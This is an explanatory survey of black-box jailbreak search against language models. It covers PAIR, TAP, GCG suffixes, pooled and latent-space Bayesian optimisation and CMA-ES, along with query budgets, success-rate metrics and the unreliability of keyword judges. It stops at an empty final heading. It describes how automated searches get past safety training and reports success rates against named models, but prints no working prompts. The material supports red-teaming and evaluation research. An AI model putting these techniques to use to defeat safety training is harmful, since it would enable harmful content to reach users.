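# Black-box jailbreak search in low-dimensional and latent spaces: methods, query savings and limits

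## What is a black-box jailbreak search, and what is a smaller search space?

A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some of that text is harmful, and after this first stage of training the model will produce harmful material on request. Developers therefore train it further, often on human ratings of its replies, until it answers ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted that public chatbots will not produce obviously inappropriate content when a user simply asks for it, but showed that adding the right string of characters to the request can make them produce it.

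A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand. A jailbreak search uses a program that sends a prompt, scores the reply, and uses the score to decide what to send next. Developers and outside researchers run these programs to find weaknesses before attackers do, so that they can be fixed. Most of the programs write or edit text freely. A smaller group adjusts only a vector, a few weights, a choice from a list or a cell in a grid, and a separate procedure produces the wording.

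### Three grades of access

The target model is the model under test, together with any filters around it. The searcher's options depend on how much of the target they can see.

With white-box access, meaning full access to the weights, a searcher can read the model's internal activations and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. At the next level down, the searcher sends text and receives the reply along with the log-probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used these log-probabilities to guide random changes to a string at the end of the prompt, but had to use other methods for the Claude models, which did not expose them. With black-box access, the lowest level, the searcher can only send text and receive text.

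The lower two grades differ greatly in how much progress a searcher can detect. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand. A searcher with log-probabilities sees a large improvement and keeps the change. A searcher with only text replies will almost certainly get a refusal both before and after the change, and so can't tell that it helped.

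Black-box searchers also have to limit their queries, which are prompts sent to the target model. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair ASR* that commercial services impose quotas and rate limits, and that a provider may suspend an account after a run of hostile prompts. They count each independently generated reply as one query, even when a single batched call returns several, and count calls to helper models separately.

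### The search as an optimisation problem

Write q for the request, M for the target model and J for the judge, the classifier or language model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Let z be the search variable, the quantity that the program may change, and let g be the decoder, which turns z and the request into a prompt. The search then tries to solve

maximise over z:  E[ J(q, M(g(z, q))) ]

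In the innermost step, the decoder writes a prompt. The target then replies, and the judge scores the reply against the original request. The expectation E is needed because models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. If the judge returns only 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability of success.

A model that refuses to give cake recipes can serve as a harmless example. A tester sends it the prompt for some z ten times, and four of the replies contain a usable recipe. The estimated score of that z is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.15. Many experimenters remove most of this noise by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero.

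In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) posed an earlier form of the problem, which was to find a prompt P whose reply R passes the judge. This is the special case in which z is the prompt itself and the decoder returns it unchanged. Restricting z to a smaller space cannot raise the best attainable score, because a search over all prompts already includes every prompt the decoder can produce. The restriction can only help by reducing the number of queries needed to find a good prompt.

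The judge in the formula is given the original request q, not the disguised prompt. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) chose this setup in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* because a request's malice may not show once it is reworded. Chao and colleagues instead gave their judge the candidate prompt for context.

### Free-form search

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), by Chao and colleagues, is the usual reference point. An attacker language model writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the prompt, reply and score go back into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker revises the prompt. Several such conversations run in parallel, using at most 90 queries per request. On the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a standard test set, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and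 none against Claude 2.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned the chain into a tree. In each round of its method, TAP, the attacker writes several variations of each prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model prunes those that look unpromising before they are sent. The rest go to the target, and TAP keeps only the prompts with the highest-scoring replies for the next round. When the researchers limited the branching to one variation per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they kept the branching and dropped the pruning, success stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the search used nearly twice as many queries.

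Token-suffix search works at the lower level of individual tokens. Zou and colleagues leave the request as it is and append a string of tokens, which they adjust to make an affirmative opening to the reply as likely as possible. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements at each position, tests a random batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The shortlist matters because 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10^90 suffixes. Chao and colleagues estimate that GCG still needs around 256,000 evaluations of the target per request. Because it needs gradients, GCG cannot run on a black-box target. The searcher can instead run it on a proxy, a different model with open weights, and then try the finished suffix on the target. Zou and colleagues reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, and 2.1% on Claude.

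### Four kinds of smaller space

The searches with a small z differ mainly in what z is.

A point in the smaller search space can be a vector of real numbers, which a decoder, such as a language model or a lookup of the nearest known words, turns into text. Ideally, neighbouring vectors yield similar prompts with similar scores, so each query also gives some information about nearby points. GASP, a suffix-search method, relies on this when it applies Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to choose the next query.

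A smaller search space can be a list of known attacks. Shukla and colleagues collected 70 jailbreaks, and the decoder applies the chosen one to the request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of 30. Trying every attack on every request still takes many queries. Shukla and colleagues estimate that testing about 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take about 100,000.

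A smaller search space can be a set of weights for how strongly each of several ingredients should shape the prompt. *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights, and a language model writes the blend. The weights must add up to one, so with three ingredients the search has only two numbers to choose. If the first two weights are 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the third must be 0.2.

The smaller search space can also be a grid of descriptors. For example, ten topics by twelve styles makes 120 cells. The search picks a cell, and a language model writes a prompt to fit it. Such a search usually aims to fill many cells, while the other methods look for one good prompt. It overlaps with free-form search because the wording within a cell is still open. He et al. group Rainbow Teaming, the best-known grid method, with PAIR and TAP as attacks driven by a language model.

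### "Low-dimensional" and "latent"

The literature uses "low-dimensional" and "latent" close together, but they mean different things. "Low-dimensional" refers to how many numbers the search has to set, while "latent" refers to what those numbers describe. A latent space is a space of vectors in which a model represents text, so that related texts tend to lie near each other.

A latent search can be very high-dimensional. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) optimises a suffix of 200 embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens inside the model. Each embedding has 4,096 coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the search covers 819,200 numbers. Mixture weights are few in number but not latent, because they don't specify where any text lies in a model's representation. A list of attacks has a length but no coordinates, so attack 12 is no closer to attack 13 than to attack 60. An argument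 that a search is efficient because its space is small therefore doesn't carry over to a space that is merely latent, and an argument based on smoothness between neighbours doesn't apply to a bare list.

LARGO and two other attacks also fall outside black-box search because they need the target's internals. LARGO adjusts its vectors by gradient descent and then has the same model turn the result into text. That text can be used on other models, but the search itself requires the weights. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) swaps words for synonyms and keeps a swap if it moves the prompt's hidden-layer representation closer to the average for harmless prompts. It therefore searches over text but uses the latent space for feedback. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) shifts the embeddings of the request's own tokens so slightly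 that rounding each to its nearest token restores the original wording, so someone with text-only access could submit only the original request.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests for which the judge records a success. It is a share of requests and not of replies, so a search that gets more tries has more chances to score. Success@K makes the allowance explicit: it is the share of requests for which at least one of the first K attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

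P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 0.01, where a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, with no improvement in the attack. Real searches adjust after failed attempts, so the formula does not describe them exactly, but their success rate still rises with K. When *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* ran its library of attacks against GPT-5.2 in order of past success, Success@1 was 36%, Success@3 was 69% and Success@5 was 77%. An attempt in that study is one run of one attack from the library, which may take more than one query.

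The number of queries allowed can also change which method looks better. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, He and colleagues compared TAP with simple random perturbation of the prompt. TAP had the higher success rate after five queries (60.5% against 43.5%) but the lower one after a hundred (91.5% against 96.0%).

Average query counts can mislead when they leave out failed searches. Chao and colleagues report an average of 56 queries per success for PAIR on Llama 2, counting only the successful searches. PAIR succeeded on 4 of 100 requests and used all 90 allowed queries on each of the other 96. Including those failures, it used about 2,200 queries per success.

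A search over a small z can use the same z for every request or choose a different one for each. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the share of requests broken by the best single setting of an adjustable attack with the share broken by at least one setting. The second share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher across two attack families and three target models.

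### Why keyword judging overstates success

The cheapest judge checks the reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if none appear. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints such a list, taken from Zou and colleagues, with about thirty entries that include apologies and the word "illegal". Researchers still use keyword rules because they are fast and free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, used one to label about 215,000 replies.

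However, a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a language model using a stricter rubric, based on whether the reply is specific and convincing, counted 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In their LARGO experiments, Li, Wang and Mao tried to fix the rule by also requiring words from the request to appear in the reply, but a reply that only repeats the request would still pass.

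The stricter rubric comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who had people rate 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did. It also ranked the attacks badly, with a correlation of −0.39 between its ranking and the human one. They suggest this is partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the attacks best at suppressing refusals may also produce the emptiest answers.

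Keyword scoring can distort comparisons between attacks because the size of its error varies with the attack. In Nafi and colleagues' tests, switching from keywords to a language-model judge lowered LASH's success rate from 84.5% to 74.5% and PAIR's from 52.0% to 27.5%. Keyword scoring can also understate success, because it rejects harmful answers that mention legality or safety. In the Prompt Embedding Optimization experiments, moving away from keyword scoring lowered a GCG variant's rate from 81% to 29% on Vicuna but raised the rate of Li and colleagues' own attack on Qwen3 from 39% to 73%.

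A judge's false positives matter more in a search, because each attempt is another chance for a useless reply to pass. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of useless replies, a search that makes 50 independent attempts and stops at the first pass will report a success on about 64% of requests, even if the target never gives a useful answer. This is a reason to prefer a judge with few false positives, even if it misses many real successes. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with expert labels on 100 replies. They chose one with 7% false positives and 47% false negatives over GPT-4, which agreed with the experts more often but had 16% false positives. The keyword rule had 23% false positives.

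*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges are unreliable when the attack, the target model or the data change. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used judges and found different definitions of success built into them. Attack developers also ship their own judges. According to *TRAP* (2026), the released code for AutoDAN, a genetic search over prompts, uses a keyword rule, while the code for PAIR and TAP uses GPT-4 ratings and counts only the highest as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat every judge as a stand-in for an ideal one that would apply the intended definition of harm without error. They argue that two success rates support a claim about which attack is stronger only if both estimate the same quantity and the judges measure it validly.

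## Why can a smaller space be searched with fewer queries?

A smaller search space can help only by saving queries. The idea of shrinking the space to do this comes from attacks on image classifiers, which predate jailbreak searches on chat models.

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, usually with a probability for each possible label. An attacker with only black-box access looks for a perturbation (a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice) that makes the classifier return a wrong label.

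### Small perturbations, enlarged to full size

In *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) tried Bayesian optimisation on spam filters, using a dataset that describes each email by 57 features. In one setting it fooled a neural network after 16 queries, while random search took over 400. They left open whether the method would scale to images (a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 dimensions), because Bayesian optimisation usually gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

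*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019) gets round this problem by optimising a small perturbation and enlarging it. In the paper's illustration, the search chooses 972 numbers, an 18-by-18 grid for each of three colours. The program copies each number across a block of pixels so that the grid covers the image, clips the result to the permitted size, adds it to the image and queries the classifier. In the previous section's notation, z is the 972 numbers and the decoder g is the enlargement. The method works because useful perturbations, like images, tend to have similar values at neighbouring pixels.

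With a limit of 200 queries, this attack fooled three ImageNet classifiers on 63% to 82% of images, using an average of 13 to 22 queries per success. The strongest competing attack succeeded on 60% to 72% of images and averaged 79 to 84 queries. These averages exclude failed attacks. Counting each failure as 200 queries narrows the relative gap on one classifier, ResNet50, from 17 versus 79 queries per success to about 87 versus 156. Two competing attacks overtook the method once the limit passed 1,000 queries.

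The best size for the small space is hard to know in advance. In *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020) found that it varied from image to image on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so their program picks the size during the attack. It converts the perturbations already tried to each candidate size, fits a statistical model at each, and keeps the size whose model best explains the scores. This takes no extra queries, and it raised the success rate to 87%, from 72% with a fixed size.

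*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) cut the mean number of queries on ImageNet from 2.2 million to about 13,500. Most of that cut came from a better way of estimating gradients, because the older method in the comparison already searched a space of the same reduced size. When Tu and colleagues ran their own method with and without the reduction, the smaller space saved 35% to 40% of queries on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On ImageNet it saved at least 95%. The exact saving is unknown because the full-size search did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

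Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison for Bayesian optimisation in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*. Reducing the space lowered the mean number of queries from 169 to 104 on one ImageNet classifier, from 133 to 102 on another and from 219 to 170 on a third. Success rates rose in all three cases, though not always by much. These savings of 22% to 38% are a more realistic guide to what the smaller space contributes than AutoZOOM's headline factor of 160.

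| ImageNet attack in a reduced space | Goal | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | One chosen wrong label | 200,000 | 100% | 13,525 |
| Shukla, Willmott and colleagues | Any wrong label | 200 | 63–82% | 13–22 |
| Ru and colleagues | One chosen wrong label | 2,000 | 60% | 1,206 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Any wrong label | 1,000 | 87–98% | 102–170 |

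The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because forcing one particular wrong label is much harder than forcing any wrong label. A low query limit also keeps the average query count low, because attacks that would have succeeded with more queries are counted as failures.

All four attacks also used the classifier's probabilities, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. A jailbreak search with text-only access is more like an attack that receives only the final label. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) studies this label-only case, again using Bayesian optimisation in a structured low-dimensional subspace, and reports 10 to 20 times fewer queries than the best attacks of the time.

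### From pixels to words

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so the method needed a different measure of distance for text. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) attacked text classifiers, such as models that label a review positive or negative, by swapping words for near-synonyms. Their statistical model treats two versions of a text as similar when they have the same word in most positions. It also uses past queries to estimate which positions matter most. For long texts, the program works through blocks of consecutive words, starting with the block that affects the score most.

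Against a news classifier built on the language model BERT, the method succeeded on 77% of articles with an average of 217 queries. A greedy method using the same synonyms succeeded on 57% with an average of 367. On long film reviews, both methods succeeded more than 97% of the time, but the greedy method averaged 1,672 queries compared with 449 for the first method.

Lee and colleagues' method used fewer queries than the greedy method, even though it searched a larger space. The greedy method ranks the words once and changes each at most once, so for ten words with five options each it can reach only 41 versions of the text. Lee and colleagues' method allows every combination, about 9.8 million in total. It saved queries by learning which words mattered, and a small space is only one way to supply that kind of information. The targets were classifiers that returned numerical scores, not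 chat models.

### Why a gradient costs more in more dimensions

Many image attacks estimate the gradient from queries and then step along it. The simplest estimate moves one coordinate up and down and divides the difference in score by the distance between the two values. That takes two queries per coordinate, or 536,406 queries for a single gradient on a 299-by-299 color image.

AutoZOOM nudges every coordinate at once, along a random direction u of length 1:

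g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u

Here f is the score, β is the size of the nudge and b is a scaling factor. The estimate takes two queries in any dimension, but it becomes less accurate as the dimension grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. In d dimensions, q mutually perpendicular random directions capture on average a share q/d of the gradient's squared length. A hundred directions capture about 52% of it in 192 dimensions and 0.04% in 268,203.

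Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. They showed that a search that compares pairs of function values converges more slowly than one that uses true gradients, by a factor of at most √d, where d is the number of dimensions. They also proved that no method can do much better in general. The error after T steps shrinks like √(d/T), so T must grow in proportion to d to keep the error fixed.

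AutoZOOM reduces the search space on CIFAR-10 to 6.25% of the original dimensions, which by that formula should cut the steps sixteenfold. The measured saving was only 35% to 40%. The formula describes a worst case and assumes that the small space is as good to search as the large one.

Searching a subspace picked at random does not reduce the number of queries a gradient search needs. A random subspace with m of the d dimensions contains, on average, only m/d of the gradient's squared length. A hundred directions inside it recover 100/m of that part, or 100/d of the total, which is the same as a hundred directions recover in the full space. The smaller space helps a gradient search only if it contains more than m/d of the gradient's squared length, as the space of smooth, enlarged perturbations does for images. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) gives the usual explanation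 for the saving, that a fixed number of samples are less sparse in a subspace, and rightly adds that the subspace must be "properly chosen".

### When a random subspace contains a good point

A random subspace can still work if the score ignores most directions. A function has effective dimension k, often called its intrinsic dimension, if moving at right angles to some k-dimensional subspace never changes its value. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) uses this property in a method called REMBO, which draws a random matrix A with D rows and d columns. REMBO searches over vectors y of length d and evaluates the function at Ay, a random projection of y into the full D-dimensional space. If d is at least the effective dimension, the small space almost surely contains a point as good as the best in the full space.

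Suppose a machine has 1,000 dials, only dial 7 matters, and its best setting is 3. If each dial is set to its own random multiplier times a shared number y, we can search over y alone, without knowing which dial matters. If dial 7's multiplier is 1.5, then y = 2 reaches the optimum. If the multiplier is 0.01, however, y has to reach 300, which sets many of the other dials to values in the hundreds. Any practical search limits y and may miss that point. REMBO therefore guarantees only that, with suitable limits, the small space contains the optimum with a constant probability. Drawing several independent sets of multipliers, or projections, raises the chance that at least one of the resulting spaces contains it.

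Random projection therefore relies on long steps, which image attacks cannot take because the perturbation has to stay small. In a random subspace of 972 dimensions out of 150,528, the objective increases along the best available direction at about 8% of the rate along the true gradient, so a perturbation would have to be about 12 times as large to have the same effect. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tests this limit by drawing a new random subspace for each image, running a gradient attack with full access to the model but confined to that subspace, and recording whether it succeeds. Full access removes most of the difficulty of searching, so a failure mainly reflects the lack of a small enough adversarial perturbation in the subspace. The paper stresses that particular subspaces can probably do better than random ones.

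In practice nobody knows the effective dimension, and few functions ignore the other directions completely. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) uses a looser condition, in which ignoring the other directions may change the function's value by up to a small amount ε. When a method searches over continuous embeddings and uses a decoder to turn each vector into text, as ThinkTrap does, the condition has to hold for the decoder and the target model together, not just for the decoder.

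### Gaussian processes

Bayesian optimisation uses more computing time to make fewer queries. Its surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores at any set of points as draws from a joint normal distribution. A kernel function sets the correlation between the scores at two points, which usually falls as the points get farther apart.

A single observation shows how the surrogate learns. Suppose it starts by expecting a score of 0.30 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the first query returns 0.50. For another point, whose score has correlation ρ with the observed one, the prediction becomes

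mean = 0.30 + ρ × (0.50 − 0.30)

standard deviation = 0.20 × √(1 − ρ²)

For a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9, the mean rises to 0.48 and the deviation falls to 0.09. For a distant point with ρ = 0.1, the mean is 0.32 and the deviation is still 0.20. The query therefore provides information mostly about nearby points.

The same update with many observations uses matrices:

μ(z) = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

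σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists the past scores and m is the starting mean. K holds the covariances among the points already queried, and k holds those between the candidate z and each of these points. The noise variance s² accounts for the randomness in the target's replies. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so it is trivial for a hundred queries but slow for tens of thousands.

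Search is harder in high dimensions because a fixed number of queries leaves most candidates far from any queried point. Ten evenly spaced queries cover a line well, but the same spacing takes 100 queries on a square and 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions. Most candidates are then like the distant point in the example, and the surrogate provides little information about their scores. Ru and colleagues note that this kind of optimisation is usually limited to about 20 dimensions, but their own reduced spaces had hundreds. They handled this by assuming that the score is a sum of separate functions, each of which depends on a few coordinates.

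### Choosing the next query by expected improvement

The search now has a mean and a deviation for every candidate and must choose one to query. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate will beat the best score so far, f*, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(u) + σ φ(u),  with u = (μ − f*) / σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 0.40. Candidate A has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Candidate B has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

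- For A, u = 1, so EI = 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242 ≈ 0.054.
- For B, u ≈ −0.167, so EI = −0.05 × 0.434 + 0.30 × 0.393 ≈ 0.096.

The search queries B, even though B's predicted score is below the current best. A has an 84% chance of improving on the current best and B only 43%, but an improvement from B would average 0.22, against 0.06 from A. Some searches use a simpler rule, the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of 2, B again ranks higher, at 0.95 against 0.55 for A. Theorists judge such rules by their regret, the total score lost by not choosing the best option every time.

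Jailbreak scores cause two problems for this method. First, the best score so far is only an estimate. The previous section showed that a score of 0.40 from ten replies has a standard error of about 0.15, so a search that treats the score as exact may spend queries following up a lucky result. Second, if every query so far has ended in a refusal with a score of 0, the predicted means are all the same and only the deviations differ. The search then spreads its queries evenly, and the surrogate adds little until the first partial success.

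### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also searches over vectors but fits no surrogate. It keeps a normal distribution over promising points and moves and reshapes it in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from the current distribution and query each one.
2. Rank them by score and discard roughly the worse half.
3. Move the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the survivors.
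4. Stretch the distribution along the directions in which the survivors lay.
5. Widen the distribution if recent moves of the centre point the same way, and narrow it if they cancel out.

Suppose the search has its centre at (0, 0) and tests four candidates: (1, 0) scores 0.30, (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.40, (0, 1) scores 0.10 and (−1, 0.2) scores 0.05. It keeps the two with the highest scores and, weighting them equally, moves the centre to their average, (0.8, 0.4). The distribution also lengthens along the line from the old centre to the new one, so the next batch will contain more points in that direction.

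CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates' scores, so the judge's scale does not need to be well calibrated. But if every candidate in a round is refused and scores 0, there is no ranking and the round is wasted. The method also depends on a small space, because the covariance matrix that sets the shape of its sampling distribution has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, which is 210 for 20 dimensions and about 500,000 for 1,000. The usual default for 20 dimensions is 12 candidates a round, so 120 queries allow ten rounds.

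### Approximation error and search error

The score that a search loses has two parts. Write S_all for the best score that any prompt could reach, S_space for the best within the chosen space and S_found for the best that the search actually found. Then

S_all − S_found = (S_all − S_space) + (S_space − S_found)

The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the search error. Suppose the best possible score is 0.90, the best score in the small space is 0.70, and the search has found 0.65 after 50 queries. The total loss is 0.25, of which 0.20 is approximation error. A search of the full space has no approximation error, but if it has reached only 0.50 after 50 queries, its loss is 0.40. More queries can reduce that loss, whereas the small-space search can improve by at most 0.05.

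On MNIST, Shukla, Willmott and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when the search space had too few or too many dimensions. Searching only nine dimensions lowered the success rate, probably because so small a space contains few successful perturbations. Searching all 784 pixels also did worse than intermediate sizes, because Bayesian optimisation then needs more queries than the limit allows.

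The share of points in a space that succeed matters more than the number of dimensions. If that share is p, a search that draws points at random, with replacement, needs 1/p tries on average. If no points succeed, the search will fail however long it runs. Raising the share from 0.2% to 5% cuts the expected number of tries from 500 to 20, whether the space has three dimensions or three thousand.

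A set of requests usually includes both cases. Suppose that for 60% of requests, 5% of the points in the small space succeed, and for the other 40%, none do. Suppose also that 0.2% of the points in the full space succeed for any given request.

| Random tries per request | Success in the small space | Success in the full space |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 4% |
| 100 | 60% | 18% |
| 458 | 60% | 60% |
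| 1,000 | 60% | 86% |

The small space is far ahead at 100 tries and has nothing more to give, and the full space passes it after about 458.

### Saving queries without shrinking the space

A good initial guess can also save queries without shrinking the space. Cheng and colleagues used a proxy model's scores as their surrogate's initial guess. On CIFAR-10, this cut the mean from between 81 and 93 queries to between 14 and 19, while still searching over all the pixels. A poor guess does harm, though. On one ImageNet classifier, relying fully on the proxy lowered the success rate from 89% to 61%, and letting the program adjust how much it relied on the proxy raised the rate to 91%.

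*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) provides the strongest recent counter-evidence, because it searches the full pixel space without a proxy. The method starts from one point instead of trying to cover the space, and uses five queries nearby to sharpen its estimate of the gradient. It then takes up to 30 steps, querying the classifier after each one to update the estimate, before using another five queries to sharpen it again. For each step it picks the direction with the largest expected gain, assuming the direction helps at all. An earlier method picked the direction most likely to help, so it could not tell a steep slope from a nearly flat one if both were equally certain.

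GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries on MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, and 341 on CIFAR-10, which Suwandi and Yin count as having 1,024. Standard Bayesian optimisation needed 1,589 and 2,563, and the closest competitor needed 719 and 1,123. So high dimension alone does not make a search need many queries.

None of the eight rival methods searched a reduced space, so these results do not show that full-size search beats reduced search. Ru and colleagues averaged 95 queries on MNIST when searching a space of 196 numbers, with the same limit on the change to each pixel and the harder goal of forcing a chosen label. Their average excludes failed attacks, while GRAPE's includes them, but this makes little difference because 97% of their attacks succeeded.

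GRAPE's attack results cover only images. The method measures the slope of the classifier's raw scores, which change smoothly as the pixels change. Plain refusals from a chat model have no such slope. Suwandi and Yin add that a poor starting point can trap the search.

In a test on prompts, GRAPE searched a pool of 5,014 for the one that gave the highest accuracy on mathematics problems. Each prompt had an embedding of 128 to 768 numbers, and the program moved every proposed point to the nearest prompt in the pool. GRAPE came closest to the best prompt at every embedding size, while standard Bayesian optimisation stalled early and did worse as the embeddings grew. This is some evidence that a local search can work with text embeddings of several hundred dimensions when every prompt receives an informative score, which jailbreak searches often lack.

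## How does a search over continuous embeddings produce text?

Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES propose vectors, but a chat model accepts only text. A search over embeddings therefore needs a decoder to turn vectors into prompts. The decoder determines which prompts the search can reach and how abruptly the score changes as the vector moves. Researchers have built such decoders in three ways.

One way to turn vectors back into text is to keep a fixed pool of texts. The program computes a vector for every text in advance, the optimiser picks one of those vectors, and the target model receives the corresponding text. Decoding is exact, but the search can only find texts already in the pool.

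The optimiser can instead propose a vector for each position in the prompt, and the decoder replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. This allows any sequence of tokens, many of them gibberish, and it makes the score change in jumps. Suppose "cake" is at (0, 0) and "pie" is at (1, 0), with no other tokens nearby. Moving the vector from (0.1, 0) to (0.4, 0) changes nothing because both points decode to "cake", but moving it from (0.49, 0) to (0.51, 0) changes the word to "pie".

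A language model can also do the decoding. The optimiser proposes a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors that replaces ordinary token embeddings in the input of an open-weight model, which then generates text. The text is usually fluent, but distant soft prompts may produce the same sentence, and close ones may produce different sentences.

### Picking from a pool

Bayesian red teaming selects its text from a pool of existing utterances. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used it to find inputs that draw offensive replies from chatbots. The pools held between 63,000 and a million utterances, taken from dialogue datasets or written by a language model. A sentence encoder turns each utterance into a vector. A classifier scores each exchange from −1 to 1, where anything above 0 counts as a success, and a Gaussian process predicts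 the scores of utterances not yet tried. The program chooses the next batch by expected improvement, minus a penalty for resembling earlier successes, because the aim is a varied set of successful inputs.

The main experiments allowed 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot. The table gives the percentage of those queries that drew an offensive reply.

| Pool | Size | Random picks | Most offensive inputs first | Bayesian search | Bayesian search with editing |
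|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (model-written) | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 39.1 |
| OPT-66B (model-written) | 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 65.2 |

The Bayesian search found 2 to 13 times as many offensive replies as random picking from the same pool. But trying the most offensive inputs first, which needs no feedback from the chatbot, did better than the Bayesian search on three of the five pools. When Lee and colleagues added each input's offensiveness to its vector, the search matched or beat this simpler method on all five pools, though on three of them the difference was less than one percentage point.

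In the ConvAI2 row, the pool limits what the search can achieve. If 1.1% of random picks succeed, the pool contains roughly 1,300 successful utterances, so even a perfect search could succeed on at most about 6.4% of 20,000 queries. The Bayesian search reached 4.3%, finding about two-thirds of the successful utterances after querying a sixth of the pool. The remaining gap was mostly approximation error.

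The version with editing avoids this limit by replacing words in the pool's utterances. One Gaussian process predicts which utterance is worth editing, and another predicts which replacement will score best. On ConvAI2, editing raised the rate from 4.3% to 44.0%. The best competing method, a language model fine-tuned on the pool's successful inputs, reached 16.4% and first needed the chatbot's replies to the whole pool.

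These percentages are not jailbreak rates, because they are shares of queries rather than requests, and an offensive reply to small talk is a different failure from answering a request the model should refuse. The classifier also scores the input and reply together, so an offensive input may raise the score by itself. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by removing offensive inputs and repeating the test. Random picking from ConvAI2 then succeeded 0.8% of the time, and the editing version with input scores added succeeded 21.2%.

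### Rounding to the nearest token

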